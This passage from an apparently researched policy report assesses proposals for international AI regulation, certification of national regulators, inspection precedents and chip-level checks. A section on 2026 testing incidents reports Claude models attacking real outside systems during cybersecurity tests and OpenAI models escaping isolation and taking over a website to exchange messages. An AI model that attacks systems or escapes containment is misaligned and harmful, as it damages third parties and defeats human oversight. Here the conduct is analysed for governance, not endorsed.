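The order tells the leading agencies to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but does not mention NIST's AI testing centre. The centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we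 need* says the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that neither the government nor the companies have any legal duty to act on its findings.

The centre is also struggling. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that it receives $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre still issues guidance and is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

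The government could not easily make the scheme compulsory. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes an executive at the security company Black Duck, who calls voluntary testing "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress" because existing national-security laws offer no obvious basis for forcing a developer to submit a model. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, would establish federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. In September Trump instead asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", but did not explain how the government would check it.

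The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has about eight times the American centre's budget but no more legal power. It is part of a government department, and no statute lets it demand a model, fine a developer or delay a release. Developers do give it models before release, partly because its testers find problems the companies have missed, but a company that expected a damaging result could decline.

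**China.** The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued the country's main rules for generative AI in 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. This makes China the only one of the four with something close to a licence before release. Officials can also test or suspend a service, demand explanations of its training data, and have foreign services blocked. But the rules don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, and they deal much more with illegal and politically sensitive content than with loss of control.

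### The network of institutes

The testing bodies compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

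The network ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The February exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. The July exercise covered agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) reports that the institutes tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

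The purpose was to improve the tests more than to grade the models. Two institutes can give the same agent the same task and get different results because one allowed it more time, provided better tools or scored a partial success differently. The AI Safety Agency would need this work before it could enforce anything, because an international ban could not rest on a test whose result depended on which institute ran it. In July 2026 the network published NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a good-practice guide that starts with how to define a test's purpose and choose a test.

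UK AISI does not list the United States among the participants in the agent tests, but the country remains active in the network and hosted its members in San Diego in December 2025. NIST (2026) said its centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement.

The network can advise but not regulate. It has no treaty and cannot require a company to hand over a model, and most of its members can't do so at home either. The AI Safety Agency could save years of work by adopting the network's methods as a first set of standards, but it would then have to persuade China to accept methods that China did not help write.

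### What the new powers would change

In October 2023 the Trustless Computing Association described its plan as "complementary rather than alternative" to the AI superpowers' own initiatives. That description fits some of the proposed powers but not the ban.

The overlap would be greatest in Europe, where the AI Office already evaluates models, receives reports of serious incidents and can require a developer to reduce a risk. If the AI Safety Agency did the same work, a developer would have to answer two sets of questions about one model, possibly with two deadlines and two definitions of an incident. The treaty could avoid most of this duplication by letting the AI Office carry out the evaluation and send the agency its results.

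The agency would add much more in the United States and the United Kingdom, where testing is voluntary. But the American government has chosen to keep it voluntary. CAISI would be the agency's natural technical partner in Washington, yet its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which would require it to resist a body much like the agency. The legal obstacle is that the Senate would have to approve the treaty, and Congress would probably have to pass a law before anyone could enforce the ban on American companies. The June order would not itself be a legal obstacle, because a president can revoke an executive order and Congress can override it with legislation.

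The proposed ban on research, development and training would be new almost everywhere. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, as well as military and national-security uses. China's 2023 rules exclude models that the public cannot use. A laboratory that trained a very dangerous model and used it only internally might therefore fall largely outside both systems. This gap is the strongest argument for an additional power, although inspectors would find these activities the hardest to detect.

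Conflicts would arise when two authorities judged the same model differently. For example, the AI Office might allow a model on the condition that its developer add monitoring, and the AI Safety Agency might then declare the model dangerous. The EU would have to change its law before the Office could carry out the ban, because the existing law would allow the model. If the agency cleared a model and the Office restricted it, the developer would want to know whether the agency's approval had any effect in Europe.

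A treaty could settle both cases by treating the agency's standards as a minimum. The agency's ban would apply everywhere, and governments could still be stricter. This would fit the association's principle of subsidiarity, but it would make the agency less attractive to developers, who would gain another regulator on top of their existing ones. The plan does not specify whether the agency's standards would be a minimum or replace national ones.

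In 2023 the association expected existing efforts to matter little and predicted that the AI Act would be "very insufficient and delayed". It was right about the delay, since enforcement against general-purpose models began three years later and the rules for high-risk uses have been delayed further. But the act specifies who can inspect a model, how large a fine can be and which court hears the appeal, which the association's proposal does not.

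### The interim rules for AI and social media

The association expected its organisations to take a few years to become operational, and wanted the security body to regulate companies in the meantime. In June 2023 the Trustless Computing Association proposed that this body, now the IT Security Agency, should issue rules for all AI and social media providers "much stronger than those of the EU or any other nation" shortly after its creation. There were three to begin with:

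- Providers would have to offer a subscription as the default alternative to any free service paid for by advertising. Subscribers would get full control over the algorithms that choose their social media feeds or filter a chatbot's replies.
- Providers would have to confirm the identity of every new and existing user about as thoroughly as a bank does, although users could still post under a pseudonym.
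- Users would have to attach unique identifiers to any content in their posts that AI or other people had made, and to its source. Those who failed to do so would face strong legal liability.

The association's 2024 summaries of the agency leave these rules out, but they keep social media in its mandate.

In some respects EU law already goes further than the association's interim subscription rule. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest digital companies, because Facebook and Instagram users had to choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. The Act required Meta to offer an equivalent service that used less of their data as well. A company could therefore follow the association's rule and still break EU law. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, also requires very large platforms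 to offer all users a feed that does not depend on profiling. The interim rule would give subscribers much more control than that, but would guarantee nothing to people who could not pay.

The EU has no general duty for platforms to identify their users. The British campaign group Clean Up The Internet quotes a Commission plan to explore "voluntary user verification tools", which could use the digital identity wallets that EU residents are due to receive by the end of 2026. The Commission did fine X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly over its blue tick. Anyone could buy "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were, according to ICTbusiness' *US Prepares Draft for New AI Rules*. The offence was misleading users about verification, so X could have complied by dropping the "verified" claim.

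A universal check would also conflict with the EU's data-protection principle that companies should collect no more personal data than they need. A company doesn't need to know who someone is for its chatbot to give them a recipe. The closest existing model is Chinese law, which requires users to register under their real names but lets them display another name. South Korea introduced a similar rule for large websites in 2007. In 2011 hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of two popular services there, and a year later the Constitutional Court struck the rule down, finding that it restricted free speech without clearly reducing abuse.

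The interim rules were meant to apply before the association's certified systems existed, so providers would have had to collect identity records on the ordinary computers that the association considers unsafe. The association could reply only that its certified systems, once available, would protect the records much better than Korean websites did.

**Disclosure of AI content.** EU law now covers much of this part of the proposal. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are interacting with certain AI systems, and AI-generated or altered content, including deepfakes, must carry labels and machine-readable marks, as the law firm Sorainen (2026) explains. These duties mostly apply to companies that make AI systems and organisations that use them professionally. The association's rule would apply to ordinary users and would also cover other people's material that they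 share. Someone who reposted a friend's holiday photograph without an identifier could be liable. Most photographs, jokes and quotations online have no such identifier, so users could not comply until somebody had built a worldwide register.

The interim rules also fit poorly with subsidiarity, which the Trustless Computing Association includes in its mission. Europe's debate about children and social media suggests that countries can settle such questions themselves and that they disagree for legitimate reasons. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Greece and Poland are considering a minimum age of 15, while Spain and France are considering 16. Each government can follow its own voters without making the others' rules unworkable. The same is true of subscription offers and, mostly, of identity checks.

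A common technical format for machine-readable marks would pass the subsidiarity test, because an image made in one country can circulate in another within minutes, and every platform needs to be able to read the mark. An international standards body could write the format without any power over subscriptions or users' names, and each country could decide who was liable for a missing mark. As with certification, EU members probably could not accept the wider rules unless the Union itself joined the treaty.

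### The 2026 testing incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are useful for assessing the two-agency design because containment failed and the models also behaved badly.

An outside evaluation partner built the environments for the exercises. The partner told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access and should retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. However, a configuration error had left the environments connected to the internet. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, which is standard in tests meant to measure what a model can do.

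Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That search missed some transcripts, including those of a January incident that the company found in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

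The security question is why a model under test could reach the internet. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the partner had isolated the environments as intended. No model had to break through a barrier to get out, unlike in a case OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, in which several of its models escaped an isolated test environment.

The safety question is why the models attacked real systems once they could reach them. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

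Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. When Anthropic reran parts of its transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. One internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real, but in most reruns it carried on. Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide what they had done or pursued goals beyond the assigned task.

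Anthropic also built a simulated version of a badly configured exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Suppose, using an invented figure, that one test environment in 1,000 has an open connection by mistake. The chance of a harmful action in a given test would be

0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008 for Mythos 5, and 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003 for the newer models

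If better checks reduced such mistakes to one in 100,000, the figure for Mythos 5 would fall to 0.000008, a much larger improvement than better conduct would bring. But this calculation assumes that the model has no influence over the connection. A model that can break out, as OpenAI's did, can create a connection itself, so containment depends partly on its conduct. Monitoring can also depend on conduct. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

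### Who could act under present law

The AI Office has the clearest powers. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began. It can now demand documents, test the released models and require changes. The AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, also requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

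However, the AI Act does not clearly cover these incidents. Anthropic runs tests of this kind before release, and one of the models was for internal research. The act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue either way about whether it covers a test that reached the real world by accident. The act also defines a serious incident by its harm, such as serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in may not qualify. The Office has no comparable power over the evaluation partner, because the partner did not provide the model.

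Reporting also depends on the company noticing the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and a legal duty to report it promptly would have made no difference before then. The public may learn little even when a company does file a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a separate case from the spring, in which OpenAI's agents took over a disused website to exchange messages. The Commission confirmed that it had a report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it.

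In the United States, the June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main computer-crime law generally requires intentional access without authorisation. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that intent against staff who believed they were running a closed exercise, and a model cannot be a defendant. The organisations whose systems the models entered could sue for their losses. CAISSI cannot investigate without the companies' consent, although NIST now lists recommended practices for preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

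British police would face a similar problem of intent, and the AI Security Institute has no investigative powers. On 4 August the institute reported an incident of its own, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. China's rules for public AI services would not apply to a private test abroad.

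The most thorough outside investigation therefore depends on a contract. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. That is more access than any of the four governments is known to have obtained, but another company could refuse such an agreement.

### What the two agencies would have done

Unlike the AI Office, the IT Security Agency would have had authority over the evaluation partner. The association's 2023 text required certified systems for adversarial testing and applied the requirement to controls "both internal and external" to a provider's own infrastructure. An approved test environment would have needed proof that it was isolated.

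But much of the agency's certification scheme would not have helped. Witnesses in a chip factory cannot prevent a technician from choosing the wrong network setting five years later, and jurors at the door of a server room would probably not notice it. An automatic check would have been more useful. Before each test, the system would try to reach an outside address and would not start if it got an answer. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they test unreleased models without safeguards. The agency would have contributed most by making such requirements binding on every developer and sending inspectors to check compliance.

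The AI Safety Agency would probably not have prevented the incidents. Anthropic's own checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this serious, because the company had never tried an exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. An agency using the best tests of the time would have had the same gap. But once Anthropic disclosed the problem, the agency could have ordered all developers to search their records, suspended similar tests until someone had checked the connections, and added the new kind of exercise to its standards.

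It is less clear that the agency could have banned Mythos 5. Its power to ban models is meant to prevent catastrophes, and the harm here was limited. The replication result shows that the model was reckless in a particular situation, but not how likely it was to cause a disaster. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody tells the model to attack anything and the normal safeguards are on. The power to set standards would have been more useful than a ban.

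The incidents give one reason to keep the two agencies separate. An AI Safety Agency that tested dangerous models would have to switch off their safeguards, as Anthropic's partner and the British institute did, so it could itself cause incidents. A separate security agency could inspect the test environments without judging its own work.

Investigations are harder to divide between the two agencies. In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as operational failures, so they would have gone to the IT Security Agency. Its inspectors could have corrected the connection, confirmed the repair and closed the case. The evidence that the models had behaved badly came from two more months of work on the same transcripts, and the AI Safety Agency might never have had a reason to start that work. The treaty would need to send every serious incident to a joint team and require both agencies to agree before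 closing a case.

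## An agency that certifies national regulators

An international agency could avoid much of the overlap with bodies such as the EU's AI Office by auditing national regulators and leaving them to oversee companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield combines this idea with control over the supply of advanced chips. National regulators would license frontier AI, and an International AI Agency would check that they did so properly. A Secure Chips Agreement would stop exports of advanced chips to countries whose regulation the agency had not certified. Belfield also proposes a joint project to build frontier AI, similar to the Lab but limited to the United States, its allies and their companies.

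### From a national licence to a chip ban

Suppose a company in the United Arab Emirates, which imports many AI chips, wants to train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the compute threshold Belfield has in mind. The company would notify the national regulator before starting, and submit a risk assessment and its plans for preventing theft of the model. The data centre would report how much its chips were being used, and the regulator could send auditors to check. Independent testers would evaluate the finished model, and the regulator could block its release. Belfield expects countries to add these powers gradually, as models become more dangerous.

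The International AI Agency would then check whether the Emirates applied the common standard. It would begin by reviewing documents. For example, it could compare a company's published safety policy with independent testers' findings, or check that the company had notified the regulator before a release. Later it could monitor chips remotely, without seeing what they were computing. Visits to the largest data centres would come last. Belfield points out that the IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after it was founded.

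If the Emirates failed the audit, the countries that make advanced chips would stop selling it large quantities of them until it corrected the faults. Belfield borrows this step from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards. He argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control, while many steps in making an advanced AI chip depend on one to three companies. A useful registry of these chips could start with reports from six firms: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The restrictions would affect only about one in 400,000 chips.

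A country that lost its certificate would keep the chips it already had. Belfield replies that chips go out of date quickly, so a country without new ones would soon fall behind. But training a frontier model takes only months, so a government could finish a dangerous model before the shortage slowed it down.

Belfield also considered smuggling "relatively small and insignificant". That now looks optimistic, since the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later gave a middle estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024.

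The bigger uncertainty is whether the United States would keep withholding chips that its companies want to sell, since a country has little reason to seek a certificate if it can buy the same chips without one. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited chip exports to most countries and relaxed the limits for buyers that met security conditions. This was the closest thing yet to a Secure Chips Agreement, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. That December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

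### Certifying jurisdictions

The idea of certifying governments comes from *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposed an International AI Organization that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. One possible standard would require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms.

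Trager had also worked with Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind on the Advanced AI Governance Organization, the standard-setting body mentioned at the start. In that work, Trager and his co-authors ranked the monitoring options by how intrusive they are. Countries can report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An organisation can audit their regulators, or its inspectors can visit the data centres. They expected agreement to become harder with each step. Belfield's agency would combine the last two, monitoring firms and data centres as well as governments. He describes the difference between his plan and the 2023 one as "more of a spectrum".

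The plans also differ over trade. Trager and Harack's main penalty is an import ban, under which certified countries would refuse products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. This would be very hard to apply to ordinary goods, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used a model from an uncertified country to design a car's brakes. The ban would work better for direct access to the models, and Belfield's restriction on chips is even easier to check at a border.

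Trager and colleagues add that certification could require every country to adopt the trade restrictions in its own law. Members usually hesitate to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather let another member bear the cost. Under this rule the punishment would be automatic, and members would have to act together to prevent it. But if one of the largest markets left, others might follow, and the automatic penalties could collapse.

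Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start with whatever minimum standards they already share. In 2026 they would find few shared standards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the twenty governments address similar subjects but regulate them very differently. Seventeen define the general-purpose AI they want to govern. Fifteen of those rely on a written description or the type of content a model produces, and only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold. The agency would therefore have to persuade most countries to write new rules before it could certify their regulators.

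### The aviation and banking precedents

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits how each government oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic control. It checks the country's laws, how its inspectors are trained and whether the inspectors resolve the safety problems they find. ICAO publishes the results but cannot ground an aircraft. Governments do that by deciding which countries' airlines may fly to their airports.

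The United States runs its own assessments against ICAO standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones until September 2023, after Mexico had reformed its aviation authority to recover the rating. The system can also help poorer countries. After a 2016 audit found a serious safety concern in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyz officials, and ICAO later declared the concern resolved. This did not guarantee access to every market, since the European Union kept its ban on Kyrgyz airlines for years.

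The average country had just under 70% of the required oversight measures in place in the early 2020s, after more than two decades of audits. That is a modest result, given that every government wants to prevent crashes.

Audits can also miss serious problems. In June 2020 Pakistan's aviation minister announced that a domestic inquiry had found that 262 of the country's 860 pilots might have paid someone else to sit their exams. Later checks cleared most of the pilots, but the EU banned Pakistan's national airline for more than four years. Even the strongest regulator can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Most other countries had relied on its judgement, but they lost confidence in March 2019, and China grounded the aircraft two days before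 the United States did.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does similar work on money laundering and terrorist financing. It has no treaty, and officials from its member governments carry out most of the assessments. They judge a country's laws against 40 recommendations and its practical results against 11 outcomes. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list", and they agree to a plan of reforms. It puts the worst cases on a "black list" and can ask governments to restrict financial dealings with them. In 2025 the black list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

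Grey-listing is a strong incentive for smaller economies. Economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated for the International Monetary Fund in 2021 that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The FATF has publicly listed more than 100 countries since 2007, and over 80 have left the list after making reforms.

Better laws against money laundering have not always produced better results. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% had only low or moderate success in getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering. If an AI agency checked only statutes and organisation charts, countries would probably follow the same pattern and pass model laws that their regulators could not enforce.

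### Auditing regulators or inspecting firms

An agency that inspects firms directly needs enough specialists to examine every frontier developer, and its members share the cost. Under certification, each country pays for its own regulator, and the agency needs only enough staff to audit those regulators. This suits the United States or the EU, but would be expensive for a small country with one large data centre. Trager and colleagues would let such countries ask the international body to monitor firms for them while keeping the power to punish those firms themselves. Firms would benefit from common standards under either arrangement, because a dozen regulators could otherwise each ask for slightly different tests of the same model.

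Secrecy is the main reason to prefer certification. An inspector who examines how a company trains its models might learn methods worth billions of dollars and pass them to a rival government. National regulators could keep most of this information within their own countries, but the agency would still need some of it to set good standards. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations should then fall to 10²⁵, but a government that asked for the change would reveal that someone had made such a discovery. The government could recommend the lower threshold without explaining why, though other governments might then suspect it of trying to slow down their companies.

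Because of this secrecy, the agency depends on what the regulator tells it. A weak regulator might miss a banned training run, and a dishonest one might leave it out of its reports. The agency could find such cases only with separate evidence, such as data on chip sales or electricity use, or reports from employees. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that it might keep its own record of where AI chips are and who owns them. An agency that inspects data centres directly has an advantage inside declared ones, but it also needs outside evidence to find undeclared ones.

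A powerful country can often fail an audit with few consequences. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but never put the country on the grey list. It raised the rating in 2024 after a new law required companies to report their owners. In March 2025 the US government exempted American companies from that requirement. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but its members have not agreed to blacklist the country. ICAO raised a serious safety concern about Russia after it re-registered hundreds of leased foreign aircraft, but Russian airlines kept flying at home and to friendly countries.

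The problem would be worse for AI. If the United States failed the audit, the agency could hardly cut it off from chips that American companies design. Other members could refuse American AI services, but many of their businesses rely on them. Direct inspection would not solve this, since the United States could refuse to admit the inspectors. Both designs would put much more pressure on the Emirates than on the countries that produce most frontier models.

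Of the two, certification would still fit more easily with the proposed AI Safety Agency's commitment to subsidiarity. But an agency that only certified regulators could not enforce the worldwide ban itself. If a certified regulator allowed a model that the agency considered dangerous, the agency could only threaten to withdraw the certificate, and withdrawal might take months.

### Lessons from the nuclear and chemical inspectors

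Some critics of an "IAEA for AI" doubt that inspection achieves much when a determined government breaks the rules. Iran is their main example. In 2002 an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear facilities. IAEA inspectors found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council. The first UN sanctions came in December 2006, more than four years after the exposure. Several generations of frontier models could appear in that time.

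In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran then gradually abandoned the limits. In June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States joined in, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

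Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, responded to the 2025 attacks in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. He notes that hardly anyone doubted the inspectors' main findings, yet "bombs are still falling". He supports an IAEA for AI but thinks it would not be enough. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment much more easily than they could tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. Similarly, an AI agency could probably track the ten largest data centres, but might not notice that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up its research. The 2015 agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which left time for diplomacy, whereas the warning for some dangerous changes to an AI system might be hours or even minutes.

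The IAEA had less success in Syria. Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in September 2007, and inspectors did not reach the site until the following June. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared reactor and reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger inspection powers. Any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, which the accused government has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested one. When Syria joined in 2013, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material, which the OPCW and several governments removed or destroyed, but Syrian forces continued to use chemical weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021,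 but Russia's vetoes in the Security Council prevented stronger action. After the Assad government fell, the OPCW estimated that Syria might have more than 100 chemical weapons sites, compared with the 27 that the government had declared.

Russia itself has faced similar accusations. In 2024, the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's council and the United States imposed sanctions, but the OPCW considered the initial evidence insufficient and did not formally investigate who was responsible.

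Wasil and colleagues also describe the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and relies on countries to report on themselves. After joining it, the Soviet Union built a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff. The programme became known only when scientists began defecting in 1989. Inspections in Iran and Syria, though imperfect, produced far more information than the convention's self-reporting did.

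Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, reasonably concludes that inspectors can establish facts but major powers decide what happens next. He replies to critics that an AI agreement would only need to last until researchers learn how to build advanced AI safely, which he suggests might take 10, 30 or 50 years. Even 10 years is much longer than the United States stayed in the Iran nuclear deal, which it left after three.

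Belfield replies that the IAEA has been remarkably successful overall. It has 178 members and has built widely accepted standards for inspections. He answers the objection that software is too intangible to inspect by arguing that training AI models requires huge amounts of electricity and equipment. He concedes that scientists do not yet agree on the dangers of future models, but expects government testing to provide the evidence.

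The trade penalties in both certification plans partly address the enforcement problem. Chip exporters could impose them without the Security Council, so Russia could not use its veto to protect a friendly government. But the exporters would have their own political interests, and might overlook an ally's failures while punishing a rival's. If certification depended on alliances, nobody outside them would trust it.

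### China's regulators

Certification depends on a national regulator being able to stop a company that its government wants to succeed. China's AI regulators belong to a system led by the Communist Party, and they enforce rules most vigorously when the leadership makes an issue a priority. If a leading laboratory were a source of national prestige and its area's most valuable employer, officials might delay an inspection, accept an incomplete report or warn the laboratory before auditors arrived.

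During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local officials protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and interfering with monitoring equipment. In Xi'an, some stuffed cotton into the monitors' air intakes. Enforcement improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. The central government could do the same for AI, but only as long as it wanted the rules enforced.

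A possible remedy is to judge regulators by whether outsiders can verify their work and whether their staff are competent, without requiring political independence. China's civil nuclear regulators are a precedent. They belong to ministries under Party leadership, yet they employ capable engineers and work with IAEA inspectors. An AI auditor could use two tests that don't depend on who appoints the head of the regulator. It could give the regulator's testers a model with a known dangerous ability and see whether they find it, and it could compare the regulator's list of large training runs with electricity records.

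The precedent is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civilian facilities to offer for IAEA inspection, while an AI agency would need access to sites China did not choose. Competent regulators also cannot help if the national leadership decides to break the agreement. China has more reason to comply while it needs foreign chips, but this reason will weaken as its own chip industry improves.

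The same test would be useful elsewhere. The American testing centre belongs to a government department and has no legal power over developers, so other countries would learn little about what it can do from an audit that checked only for formal independence.

Belfield avoids much of the difficulty by expecting an agency of American allies without China. He cites general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fears of espionage. His agency would be easier to create, but it would have no agreed way to check the laboratories that its members worry about most. Trager and colleagues also accept that a small group of countries might have to start, but they want the board to include countries with and without frontier AI, so that others have a reason to join later.

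### Which checks the hardware allows

The agency could rely less on a regulator's honesty if it could check the chips themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to practical use. Some of the most important for an audit are:

| Check | What it could show | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
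| Visits to data centres | Whether the declared chips are there and intact | Available |
| Electricity use | Whether a large site is running | Available for rough detection |
| Cloud companies' records | Who used how many chips, and probably whether they were training a model | Available if the company cooperates |
| Chip registry and location checks | Whether chips have moved | Near-term |
| Meters built into chips | How much computation the chips have done | Needs research and development |
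| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a developer trained a model in the way it declared | Needs research and development |
| Approval codes from several governments | Whether all of them agreed to a training run | Speculative |

Auditors could check a large data centre without examining every chip. Suppose an operator has tampered with 1% of its chips and inspectors choose 300 at random. The chance that they miss all the altered ones is

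0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

They would therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the site had 50,000 chips or a million. This works only for chips the operator shows them.

Location checks could help find missing chips. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip can be at most 300 kilometres away, since the signal travels both ways. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

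Records from cloud companies could reveal more about what the chips are doing. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power consumption and network traffic, but nobody had systematically tested whether it would work against an operator trying to disguise the activity. A developer could also divide the work among several cloud companies, which a regulator would notice only if the companies shared their records. For example, BLOOM, a language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, which in principle could appear as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each.

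Current checks suit national regulators better than international inspectors. A regulator can order a cloud company to hand over its billing records, but Ansari considers those records of limited use for verifying a treaty. This supports dividing the work as Belfield and Trager propose, with regulators collecting the detailed evidence and an agency auditing a sample. Ansari similarly recommends starting with national rules that countries harmonise following the FATF model, and adding treaty inspections as the technology improves.

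The meters and proofs that a treaty between rivals would most need are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that the on-chip checks would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. If work had begun in April 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. A few governments can impose such features because chip manufacturing is concentrated, but Ansari thinks that concentration could end between about 2032 and 2036. New training methods may also let developers spread a training run across many smaller sites, which would make it harder for inspectors to detect.

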